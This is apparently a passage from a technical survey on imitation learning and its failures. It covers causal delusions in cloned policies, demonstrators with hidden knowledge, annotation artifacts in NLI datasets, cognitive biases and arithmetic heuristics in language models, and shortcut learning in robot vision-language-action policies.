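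*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls such an error a delusion. In its smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on the expert's choices, but without that knowledge, has to open a box at random. Because the opened box contained the prize in every recording, the model predicts with certainty that whichever box it picks will contain the prize, when the correct probability is one half.

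The mistake is in how the model updates its probabilities. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ an action and $o$ what happened next. If the expert chose the action, both the action and its outcome are evidence about $\theta$:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

If the model chose the action without access to $\theta$, the choice says nothing about $\theta$, and the middle factor has to go:

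$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

Here $do(a)$ means that the action is an intervention, like switching on the brake light by hand. A policy can learn about the hidden fact from the results of its action, but not from having taken it.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best lever and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts by pulling lever 3. Before the pull, each lever has a 20% chance of being the best. Their figures give the following chances for lever 3 afterwards:

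| How the model counts its own pull | Lever 3 pays | Lever 3 doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| As the expert's choice | 82% | 33% |
| As an intervention | 43% | 8% |

When the model counts its own pull of lever 3 as the expert's, even a failure makes that lever look better. The expert is six times as likely to pull a lever if it is the best, while a failure is only three times as likely if the lever is not the best. So each failed pull doubles the odds that lever 3 is the best, relative to each other lever. In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, a model that made this mistake settled on a wrong lever. In one of those two runs, it pulled that lever 19 times and got 5 payouts in all. With the correct formula, it found the best lever in each of three other runs.

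The policy can't learn the correct formula from ordinary recordings, however many there are. Suppose it handles the first parcel of a crate gently where the recording shows normal handling. The recording can't show how the worker would have continued from there, and switching to one that starts gently would replace a sturdy crate with a fragile one. Training becomes possible if the worker is present. The policy acts, and at every step the worker, who has heard the crate, says what she would have done. DAgger collects the same kind of answers, but Ortega and colleagues need them for a different reason, which holds even if the policy is flexible enough to fit the recordings exactly. They regarded training without a demonstrator as an open problem, though they expected little harm where the observations quickly reveal the hidden fact.

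### When a policy can catch up with the demonstrator

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, worked out when a policy with memory can eventually do as well as a demonstrator who knew the hidden fact from the start. In their setting, the fact stays the same throughout an episode. The observations must eventually reveal it, and the learner must be able to recover from early mistakes with only a limited loss of performance. Under these conditions, a learner that practices in the environment or can question the demonstrator matches the demonstrator's average performance in the long run, provided that its remaining error shrinks to zero.

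Behavioral cloning has no such guarantee. The bound for interactive learners depends on the error that remains after long experience, but the bound for cloning adds up the errors at every step, including early ones. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some problems early mistakes do make a clone perform as badly as this bound allows, even if its error on the demonstrator's recordings falls to zero over the course of an episode.

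They tested this with five levers and a noisy signal after each pull that indicated whether the lever was the right one. After 2,000 pulls, the interactive learner matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information. The clone matched the expert in some settings, but a small change in the noise could reduce it to choosing the right lever one time in five, no better than chance. Cloning worked in a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes. An error-prone expert sometimes pulls the wrong lever and then recovers, so the recordings contain more of the situations that a policy without the expert's knowledge gets into.

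Experiments with simulated robots had a similar result. The demonstrator knew the speed at which the robot was supposed to run, and in one task the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Cloned policies earned less reward on average with five steps of history than with none. Policies trained with DAgger showed no sharp drop, and in time the added history helped them predict the demonstrator's actions. Swamy and colleagues conclude that recordings alone can't rule out this kind of repetition, and that remedies like Wen and colleagues' training against an opponent therefore can't have strong guarantees.

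### Methods that assume more about the hidden cause

Later methods learn more from recordings by assuming more about how the hidden cause behaves. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates what only the demonstrator knew from disturbances that nobody saw. In its airline pricing example, the staff know about holidays and events that are missing from the data. Ticket prices also move with operating costs, which the staff don't know when they set their profit margin. Because the same cost affects several prices in a row, a clone that uses recent prices treats cost changes as decisions by the staff.

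Their solution uses older history as what statisticians call an *instrument*. Today's cost fluctuation can't have influenced prices from before it began, but those prices still contain hints about the season. Let $h_t$ be the history up to now and $h_{t-k}$ the part that ended $k$ steps ago. The method looks for a policy $\pi$ whose errors average zero whatever the older history was:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0$$

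This works only if the disturbance is purely additive to the demonstrator's action and disturbances $k$ steps apart are unrelated. The engineer also has to know $k$ or an upper limit for it, which Shao and colleagues acknowledge the data generally can't confirm. They warn against using the method in most of healthcare, where disturbances are rarely additive. In a simulated ticket market, the method came closest to the expert's rewards, while plain cloning did little better than random pricing. With $k$ at 20, it had almost no advantage over a method that ignores the staff's private knowledge, because prices that old contain little information about the present season.

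*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* adapts the diagram test to tasks with a thousand or more steps. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in the wind. The demonstrator knows which way the robot is facing. The learner gets a compass reading instead, and the wind disturbs it. The compass is a substituted cue that exists only because of hidden information, since it stands in for the direction that the demonstrator knew. The method finds from the diagram that the compass is unsafe and removes it. These are the success rates after the wind had changed:

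| | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 87.6% | 55.9% |
| Cloning with the compass | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning without the compass | 77.9% | 39.8% |
| Best method without the compass | 90.7% | 58.9% |

When the wind matched the wind in the demonstrations, the more advanced methods did about as well with the compass as without it, and sometimes better, so a test under those conditions would not have revealed the fault. The best method in each maze also practiced in the maze, which fits Swamy and colleagues' results on interaction. The approach requires a correct diagram, influences that reach back only a limited number of steps, and the same causal structure at every step. Even then, the result here is approximate because the robot's direction stays hidden.

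A measuring instrument can also change between training and use. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider a policy that moves from one hospital to another whose devices are calibrated differently. A clone that relies on the old readings has also learned the old devices' errors. Their method uses the noisy reading and the patient's previous visible condition as two indirect signs of the hidden fact, and calculates from them which action the demonstrator would choose most often for a given visible condition, across the whole population. The method requires that the two signs carry enough information to distinguish all values of the hidden fact, and that the demonstrator's rule be the same in both hospitals.

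Bo and Ghassami tested the method on the vital signs of real intensive-care patients, but they had to simulate the treatment decisions because the dataset doesn't contain any. When the patients or the measurements changed, the method's errors were lower and steadier than those of cloning. The method makes a policy less dependent on a faulty instrument, but the policy still treats patients alike if their visible condition is the same. Applied to the parcels at the first site, it would give normal handling to every parcel without double tape, because the method can't recover information about the rattle.

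### A driving teacher that sees too much

When engineers train driving policies in simulation, they often give the demonstrator information the policy lacks. The demonstrator is usually a program that reads the position and speed of every car and pedestrian directly from the simulator, while the policy has to work from sensors. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) examined this mismatch in the driving simulator CARLA. The standard demonstrator brakes for people hidden from the cameras, which gives the policy examples of braking for no visible reason. The demonstrator also has such precise data on other cars' movements that it can drive with very small safety margins, which are dangerous for a policy that has to estimate those movements.

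Nguyen and colleagues restricted the demonstrator to information the policy's sensors could plausibly pick up. It ignored road users outside the cameras' view, slowed down at night and in heavy rain, and braked near visible hazards even when it calculated that it would miss them. They then trained the same kind of policy on the same amount of data as before. On routes of about two kilometers, the policy's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. On 150-meter routes, where the score was already high, it rose from 83.6 to 84.9. The demonstrator drove as well as before, so the improvement came from basing its decisions on information the policy also had.

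The policy still lacked the detailed path that the demonstrator followed, and received only a single target point somewhere ahead. When that point lay in the next lane, the policy steered hard toward it and ignored the traffic, again relying on a substitute for the information it lacked. Changing how the network takes in the target point raised the score on the long routes to 40.7. Adding the previous and next points raised it to 42.1, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. Cars now strayed from the route more often, because steering toward the target point had also brought back cars that had drifted off.

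### Writers who know more than the model

Training a language model on human text is also behavioral cloning, with the writer as the demonstrator and the next word as the action. In the essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, written when GPT-3 was a current model, Leo Gao argues that this teaches models to make things up. A writer states a fact because they know it or have looked it up, but the text contains only the statement. If $h$ is what the writer knew, the probability of a text $x$ is

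$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution amounts to guessing what the writer knew and then writing as confidently as someone who really knew it.

Suppose, for example, that well-informed writers answer thousands of questions about composers' birth years and never need to write "I don't know." A model trained on their answers then faces 1,000 new questions of the same kind. It has learned 600 of the years elsewhere and can narrow each of the others down to ten equally likely ones. To imitate the writers as closely as possible, it should spread its probability over those ten years and give none to "I don't know." It then answers every question in the same confident tone and gets about 640 right. Gao worries most that readers can't tell from the wording which 360 or so are wrong.

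Once the model has written a wrong year, it predicts the text that follows partly from that year. Ortega and colleagues describe this as the same delusion as in the lever example, because the model treats its own guess as if a knowledgeable writer had written it. They imagine a restaurant chatbot that says the menu has cheeseburgers. Customers keep correcting it to tacos, and it agrees each time, but it goes back to cheeseburgers whenever somebody asks again.

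Gao argues that a model that knows more than the writer will also make mistakes, asking unnecessary questions and then ignoring what it knows, though he considers this less dangerous. Problems can arise even when the writer has no private facts. If people are better at mental arithmetic than the model and use a calculator only for hard sums, the model will use it too rarely. Gao expects the problem to persist in more capable models, because imitation doesn't reward a model for matching its confidence to its own knowledge.

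*Stick to What You Know* (2026) restricted the example answers in a model's later training, called fine-tuning, to facts the model had already learned. The model then made fewer false claims and kept its general abilities, as Gao's argument would predict. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) examined why fine-tuning on new facts makes a model err about old ones. It compared three explanations: limited capacity, behavioral cloning, and interference between similar facts. It found that interference was a main cause. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about a meaningless label, "Loc_fcfb42", caused no such mistakes, even when there were many new facts.

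If training on unfamiliar facts taught a general habit of bluffing, the meaningless labels should have taught it too, so bluffing is a poor explanation for these particular errors. But the errors involve facts the model had once learned, while Gao's argument is about facts it never learned. To test his argument directly, researchers would have to train one model on the answers of well-informed writers and another on answers that admit ignorance wherever the model lacks the fact, then ask both about things neither has learned.

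## What do language models inherit from the people who write their training examples?

Leo Gao argues that problems arise when writers know things the model doesn't. A model can also pick up writers' shortcuts, even when it has all the information they had. If most writers take the same shortcut, it becomes a regularity in the text, and low-temperature sampling, which favors likely outputs, can't remove it.

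The effect of a writer's shortcut depends on what the model is trained to predict. Suppose a company pays people to write false statements about photographs, and most of them just insert the word "not". A model trained to write false statements would copy the habit, which makes it an inherited rule. A model trained to judge whether statements are true may instead learn to answer "false" whenever it finds a "not". That would be a substituted cue, because none of the writers would judge a statement that way.

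### Clues in the wording

Something very similar happened in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build the training sets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers gave crowd workers a sentence (the premise) and asked them to write three new ones (the hypotheses). One had to be definitely true given the premise (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction).

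In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Without the premise, it should have had almost no information about the label. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, where always guessing the most common label scores about 35%.

To find the clues, the team measured how strongly each word goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

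$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log\frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

A word that is equally common under all three labels scores zero. If the labels are equally frequent, a word that occurs only in contradictions scores log 3, or about 1.1. The team added 100 to every count so that very rare words wouldn't top the list.

The high-scoring words suggest how the writers worked. For contradictions, they used "nobody" and "no", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which rules out nearly any other activity. For entailments, they replaced "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they often added a purpose. They may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions, where the sample premise was about two dogs running through a field and the sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

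Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns *annotation artifacts*. They also tested three more capable models that did receive the premise. The best of these scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples the simple classifier had guessed correctly and 72.7% on the others. Some of that gap may exist because the guessable examples are easier in other ways too.

### A test for one shortcut

Writers also produced entailments by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. So a model can do well by answering "entailment" whenever every word in the hypothesis appears in the premise, regardless of order. That rule fails when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor."

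McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that support the word-matching rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. They then built a conflict test called HANS from 30,000 templated sentence pairs. Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the hypothesis follows in only half of the pairs.

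Four models trained on MultiNLI predicted "entailment" for almost every sentence pair. They were nearly always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but their accuracy was usually below 10% when it didn't. Even the strongest, Google's 2018 language model BERT, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge."

McCoy and colleagues also gave part of the test to 95 crowd workers, who got 76% right. Their accuracy was 75% when the hypothesis followed and 77% when it didn't. Readers who relied on matching words would have made nearly all their mistakes in the second group. So BERT did not copy the rule from how people read, although people's writing habits probably made the rule work. When the team added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the models did very well, which suggests that the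 original data contained too little evidence for them to learn a better rule.

BERT still fails HANS when trained only on MultiNLI. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 52.4% on HANS, and only 9.5% on word-matching pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow. Larger models that answer from a prompt do much better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI with no examples in the prompt. Much stronger models have appeared since, but HANS has been public since 2019, so a high score from a new model could partly reflect memorized test items.

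### Watching the writers at work

Gururangan and colleagues inferred the writers' habits from finished sentences, whereas Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, recorded people while they wrote. In their study, 73 crowd workers wrote 1,225 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a worker read the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article and wrote a challenging question about it with four possible answers, while software logged keystrokes and working time.

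The team looked for signs of six shortcuts. Some writers spent little time or typed little. Some entered the correct answer first, probably because it was already on their mind. Some took the correct answer from the passage's first or last sentence. Others reused their own phrasing from question to question or copied wording from the passage. The team averaged each sign over all of a person's questions and combined the signs into one score, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between writers.

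To check whether these signs were related to how people think, Malaviya and colleagues gave the writers cognitive reflection tests, which consist of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Of the 59 people who had written at least five questions, 49 took the tests. The signs of shortcuts correlated moderately with the test results, and the combined score correlated most strongly. However, the team had tried up to four ways of measuring some shortcuts and kept the one that correlated best, which tends to exaggerate the correlations.

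The next test was whether the shortcuts made questions easier to answer without proper reading. Several models answered the questions with part of the input missing, and one used only word overlap. Random guessing would score 25%.

| What the reader had to go on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Word overlap only | 42.3% |
| No passage | 42.4% |
| First and last sentences of the passage | 56.0% |
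| No question | 59.5% |
| A person with 30 seconds to skim the passage | 79.8% |

These models did better on questions by the people who used the most shortcuts. The link was clearest for writers who entered the correct answer first, repeated themselves or copied, and weak for those who only worked fast or typed little. It was also much weaker for individual questions than for writers' averages, so a writer's habits predict the models' performance better than one hurried question does. Most of the pattern also appeared in 1,982 questions from another project, which used passages from many sources.

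Malaviya and colleagues trained question-answering models on questions from the one-third of writers who used a shortcut most, and tested them on the other writers' questions. For comparison, they trained models on the same number of questions from randomly chosen writers.

| Shortcut | Accuracy after training on its heaviest users | Accuracy after training on random writers |
|---|---|---|
| Little time | 84.3% | 87.4% |
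| Little effort | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Correct answer entered first | 87.3% | 87.9% |
| Answer from first or last sentence | 84.8% | 88.1% |
| Repeated phrasing | 86.9% | 86.6% |
| Copying from the passage | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| Combined score | 83.4% | 86.9% |

Five of the seven differences are between 3 and 4 percentage points. The design probably exaggerates the harm, because removing the heaviest shortcut users' questions from the test leaves harder ones. The test for a model trained on random writers' questions still includes some of the easy ones. Testing both models on the same questions would separate the effect of worse training data from that of a harder test.

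Malaviya and colleagues also read the questions and found that heavy shortcut users more often wrote invalid ones, and more often wrote ones that required only matching words with something the passage states outright. They couldn't predict when people would take shortcuts. Neither the length of the passage nor the number of questions a person had already written made much difference.

### Do models share people's errors of judgment?

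Psychologists have documented many errors that people make when they rely on rules of thumb. In *anchoring*, an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates toward it. In *framing*, people choose differently depending on the wording, for example when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" instead of a "10% mortality rate". Since language models learn from human writing, they might have picked up the same errors.

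Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models from four families, including versions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The test had 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each came in a neutral version and one with a manipulation that shouldn't matter, such as an irrelevant number. The models answered each version ten times by picking an option on a scale. With $n$ options, the score is

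$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1}$$

where $\mu_T$ is the average answer with the manipulation, $\mu_C$ is the average without it, and $k$ is 1 or -1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. On a scale with 11 options, a score of 0.163 is a shift of 1.6 options.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
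| Availability (judging by what comes to mind easily) | -0.035 | -0.068 to 0.005 |
| Escalation (sticking with a failing plan) | -0.070 | -0.119 to -0.031 |
| Confirmation (favoring evidence for one's own view) | -0.139 | -0.249 to -0.043 |
| Framing | -0.336 | -0.403 to -0.245 |
| Loss aversion (weighing losses above equal gains) | -0.586 | -0.914 to 0.031 |

Only anchoring affected the models in the same direction as it affects people, and it did so in all seven models. Framing had the opposite of its effect on people. With five decisions per bias, only these two results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. More reasoning before the answer did not reliably reduce any of the biases.

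Simply copying human judgment doesn't easily explain the framing result, because a copy should err in the same direction as people do. Kraishan suggests that later training in giving rational answers may have overcorrected the bias, but the experiment didn't test this. Kraishan took the decisions from an earlier study of 20 models, which had found biases in the human direction. Kraishan used newer models, fewer decisions and repeated answers, and can't tell which of these differences matters.

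Even the findings on anchoring vary between studies. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work by Takenami and colleagues, in which reasoning models were less prone to anchoring in price negotiations. It also cites work by Lou and Sun, in which stronger GPT models remained anchored despite instructions to ignore the anchor.

### Which stage of training do the biases come from?

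In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of instructions with good answers, and often on human ratings too. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied whether pretraining or the instruction data determines a model's biases.

Itzhak and colleagues took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction sets, Tulu-2 (normally used with OLMo) and Flan (normally used with T5). They trained all four combinations, a method they call *cross-tuning*, and repeated each run with three random seeds to see how much chance affects the result. They then scored every model on 32 biases and treated the scores as coordinates, so that the distance between two models measures how much their biases differ.

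If the instruction data determined the biases, models trained on the same instruction data should have similar biases, whereas if pretraining determined them, models with the same pretrained base should.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 1.183 | 1.327 | 11% |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 4% |
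| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 | 1% |

The pretrained base affected the models' biases more than the fine-tuning data did, though two models with the same base still differed a lot. The base also mattered more in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. In some cases, a bias kept its direction after the fine-tuning datasets were swapped between models. One example was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, the original fine-tuned OLMo scored -0.32 and the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50. After the swap, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones.

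*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports a related effect in reward models, which score answers as a human rater would. Reward models built on Llama kept different preferences from those built on Gemma, even after training on the same human ratings. Offsetting the difference took roughly 100,000 rated pairs or more.

Other results suggest that the later stages of training matter more. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), pretrained models almost never changed their answers to follow a misleading cue, such as an answer the user suggested. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that drives this behavior in finished assistants. The pattern was weakly present after pretraining, and later training made it three to five times stronger.

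These findings are compatible with those of Itzhak and colleagues, whose pretrained models also showed little belief bias before fine-tuning. On valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored -0.03. Pretraining may give a model a disposition that has little effect until fine-tuning teaches the model to answer questions, and this disposition may differ between pretrained models. If so, a developer who tested only the pretrained model could miss most of the biases that appear after fine-tuning.

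A bias that comes from pretraining may not come from people. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, and cross-tuning can't separate these influences. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists human text, human raters and model architecture as sources of bias. In most language models, each word can draw only on the words before it, which can favor certain positions in a list regardless of the training data. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the far right also had a position bias, but a model that favors the last option may not have learned to do so from people like them.

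### Shortcuts that no writer used

Arithmetic is a clearer case of a model finding its own method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete problems such as "226 - 68 =". They replaced the activity of individual parts of the network with that from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

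Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes all the answers in that range more likely. Others respond to an even first number or to results that leave a particular remainder when divided by a given number. In a simplified example, if one rule favors results from 150 to 180 and another favors results ending in 8, the strongest candidates are 158, 168 and 178, and further rules can favor 158. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection of rules a *bag of heuristics*.

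To test whether language models do arithmetic with rules of thumb, researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The rules seem to develop gradually. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public snapshots from different points in its training, the rules already explained most of the model's arithmetic in the earliest snapshot that could do arithmetic well.

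Later studies agree with parts of this account but differ on how models do arithmetic. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons for bare sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved an addition or subtraction in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful attempt corrected more than 97% of the failures. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by rotation, which would be more unified than a bag of separate rules.

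Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the hundreds, tens and units digits. In one example, they replaced the activity of the units group while the model was computing 347 + 231, and only the units digit changed, giving 573 instead of 578. They conclude that models use structured processes and not merely heuristics.

A model can work on separate digits and still use a rule of thumb. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models that write an answer from left to right check only one digit ahead for a carry. In 283 + 518, the hundreds add up to 7 and the tens to 9, so checking only the tens suggests that nothing carries into the hundreds. But the units add up to 11, which raises the tens to 10 and the hundreds to 8, giving 801. With random digits, a carry from the units reaches the hundreds in about 4.5% of three-digit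 sums, so a rule that ignored such carries would get the first digit right in the other 95.5%.

The model probably adopted this rule because it has to write the leftmost digit of the sum first, rather than inheriting it from people. People who add on paper start from the right and don't need to look ahead.

Baeumel and colleagues also describe earlier findings that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, one pathway estimates the sum and another works out its last digit. Yet when asked how it added two numbers, the model described the carrying method taught in school, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). It presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, but not the method it used.

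### How to show that a bias came from people

A model error that resembles a human one is weak evidence that the model inherited it. McCoy and colleagues' check with crowd workers is an easy first step, because it shows whether people and models fail on the same items. If they fail on different items, as they did on HANS, the model probably didn't copy the way people judge. Even if they fail on the same items, the model's errors might come from its architecture or from some feature of the task that also misleads people.

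Stronger evidence would come from changing only the writers. To test for anchoring, for instance, researchers could write 10,000 estimation questions that each mention an irrelevant number. One group would answer them as written, and another would answer with the number removed. The researchers would then train two copies of the same model on the questions with the number included, each copy using one group's answers. If people pass on their anchoring, irrelevant numbers in new questions should pull the first copy's estimates more strongly. If both copies are equally anchored, the bias must come from something they share, such as pretraining or the architecture.

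The same experiment is much harder to run on pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different collections of text but decided it was too expensive. Researchers would also need text written by people, and recent collections include text generated by models. Qwen2.5's developers used earlier Qwen models to filter its pretraining text and to generate some of it, so a bias in Qwen2.5 could have come from those models.

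## What goes wrong when robots and cars meet conditions the demonstrations did not cover?

Developers train general-purpose robot policies much as they train language models, by collecting recordings from many sources and fitting one network to all of them. The result is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which starts from a network that can already answer questions about images and learns to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

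The widely used Open X-Embodiment collection contains over a million episodes, but policies trained on it can fail even at tasks it includes. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three such policies in simulation by instructing them to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead, a task that occurs only in another part.

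### How separate recordings create a shortcut

Open X-Embodiment combines datasets that different teams recorded independently. Each team typically filmed a few kinds of task from a few camera positions, and the teams' images look quite different. The camera view therefore indicates which dataset a recording came from, and so which tasks are likely. A policy can lower its loss by recognizing the view and making the movements that usually accompany it. The view is then a substituted cue, because the demonstrators were following an instruction and would have moved the same way wherever the camera stood.

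Suppose two datasets of equal size have no tasks and no camera views in common, and that within each dataset the task and the view are unrelated. Xing and colleagues measure the link between task $u$ and view $v$ across the combined data by their normalized mutual information, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other:

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

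Here $I$ is how much the view reveals about the task, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of variety in bits. Entropy is 0 for a single value, 1 for two equally common values and 2 for four equally common values. $C$ is the sum of four entropies, one for the tasks and one for the views in each of the two datasets.

If each team films one task from one position, $C$ is 0 and the link is 1, so the view alone identifies the task. If each team films four tasks from four positions, all equally often, $C$ is 8 and the link drops to 1/3. The view still identifies the dataset, but it only narrows eight tasks to four, and the policy needs the instruction or the objects to choose among them.

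Overlap between the datasets weakens the link further. If $S$ measures the overlap, from 0 for none to 4 for complete, the link is at most $(4-S)/(C+4-S)$. In the example with four tasks and four positions, sharing half the tasks raises $S$ from 0 to 1 and lowers the limit from 0.33 to 0.27.

The team tested this in LIBERO, a standard set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. They built two training sets, each with its own range of camera views and its own object positions. They then tested policies with the views from one set and the object positions from the other. A policy that relied on the view would make the movement that had accompanied that view in training.

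The researchers tested a Diffusion Policy and two VLAs, MiniVLA and π0. Policies trained on the least varied datasets, or on those whose views were furthest apart, relied completely on the view and never succeeded. As the researchers widened the two ranges of views or moved them closer together, the policies stopped following the view and only later began to succeed. The success rate alone would not have shown the first part of that improvement. Adding object positions helped the VLAs but not the Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it receives no instructions to indicate which object matters.

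More variety can also reduce performance. When the researchers raised the number of camera views from two to ten by giving every task its own view, MiniVLA's success in the swapped test fell to zero, because each view now identified a single task.

Researchers trained π0 on a real robot arm to handle one object filmed by camera A and another filmed by camera B. When they swapped the cameras, π0 often handled the wrong object and succeeded in only 20% of attempts. After they added demonstrations of a third object filmed by both cameras, success rose to 75% and π0 stopped choosing the object by camera view, although it still had no demonstrations of the swapped combinations.

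Researchers dispute whether such failures come from poor coverage or from misleading coincidences. These results suggest that coincidences matter separately from coverage, at least for a cue as simple as a camera position. Ten views cover more than two, but success fell because view and task coincided more closely. Adding the third object weakened the coincidence without covering the combinations in the test, and success rose. Large collections contain many coincidences at once, and Xing and colleagues could not identify the ones that policies trained on Open X-Embodiment rely on.

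### When "red" means "down"

A policy can respond to every instruction and still have learned the wrong meaning. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated coffee-making task in which a robot had to grasp one of two objects, one higher than the other. The instruction identified the object by position or color. Training had covered all the objects and locations, so the policies could already make the necessary movements, but the test combined the objects and locations in new ways. For example, the word "red" had gone with a downward movement in training, while in the color test the red object was at the top.

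| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

The figures show how often each model grasped the correct object, and guessing would give 50%. GR00T-N1.6 was almost always wrong about color. It seems to have moved down for "red" and up for "blue", as those words had required in training. If it had ignored the color and always moved down, it would have been right every time with "blue".

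Being-H0.5 tended to grasp the upper object regardless of the instruction. π0.5 often stopped early. The researchers suspect that the word "red" prompted a downward movement while the image prompted an upward one, and that the two canceled out.

The demonstrators used the word "red" to find an object, but the policy used it to choose a direction, so the link between "red" and "down" is a substituted cue. The stalled cars in Codevilla and colleagues' experiments misused their own speed in much the same way.

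In another task, the policies learned to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. When instructed to pack fries and then a drink, they tended to start with the burger, as every training sequence had. The policies had also learned to pack fries once a single burger remained on the tray, so they skipped the first step if the tray held only one burger at the start. The number of burgers is a substituted cue like the brake light, because the robot's own actions changed it during training.

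Xing and colleagues attribute such shortcuts to how teams collect data. The researchers who ran the coffee test put more blame on the network's design. They argue that compressing a vision-language model so that it runs fast enough to control a robot degrades its ability to interpret words and images. If so, a policy might reach for the wrong object because it can no longer identify the right one.

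### Can the policy still find the object?

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility in six VLAs. Earlier studies had found that policies often keep much of their success on the original LIBERO scenes even without an instruction. A newer test, LIBERO-PRO, breaks the link between objects and places. One version swaps the requested object with another and leaves the instruction unchanged.

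After the swap, five of the six models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

A second version of the test kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, one that had been somewhere else when it was the target in training. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA relied on the familiar scene and went to the place that belonged to its original task, so the new instruction barely affected where they reached. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 responded to the instruction, but they used the object's name as a cue to go to where that object had been in training instead of where it was now.

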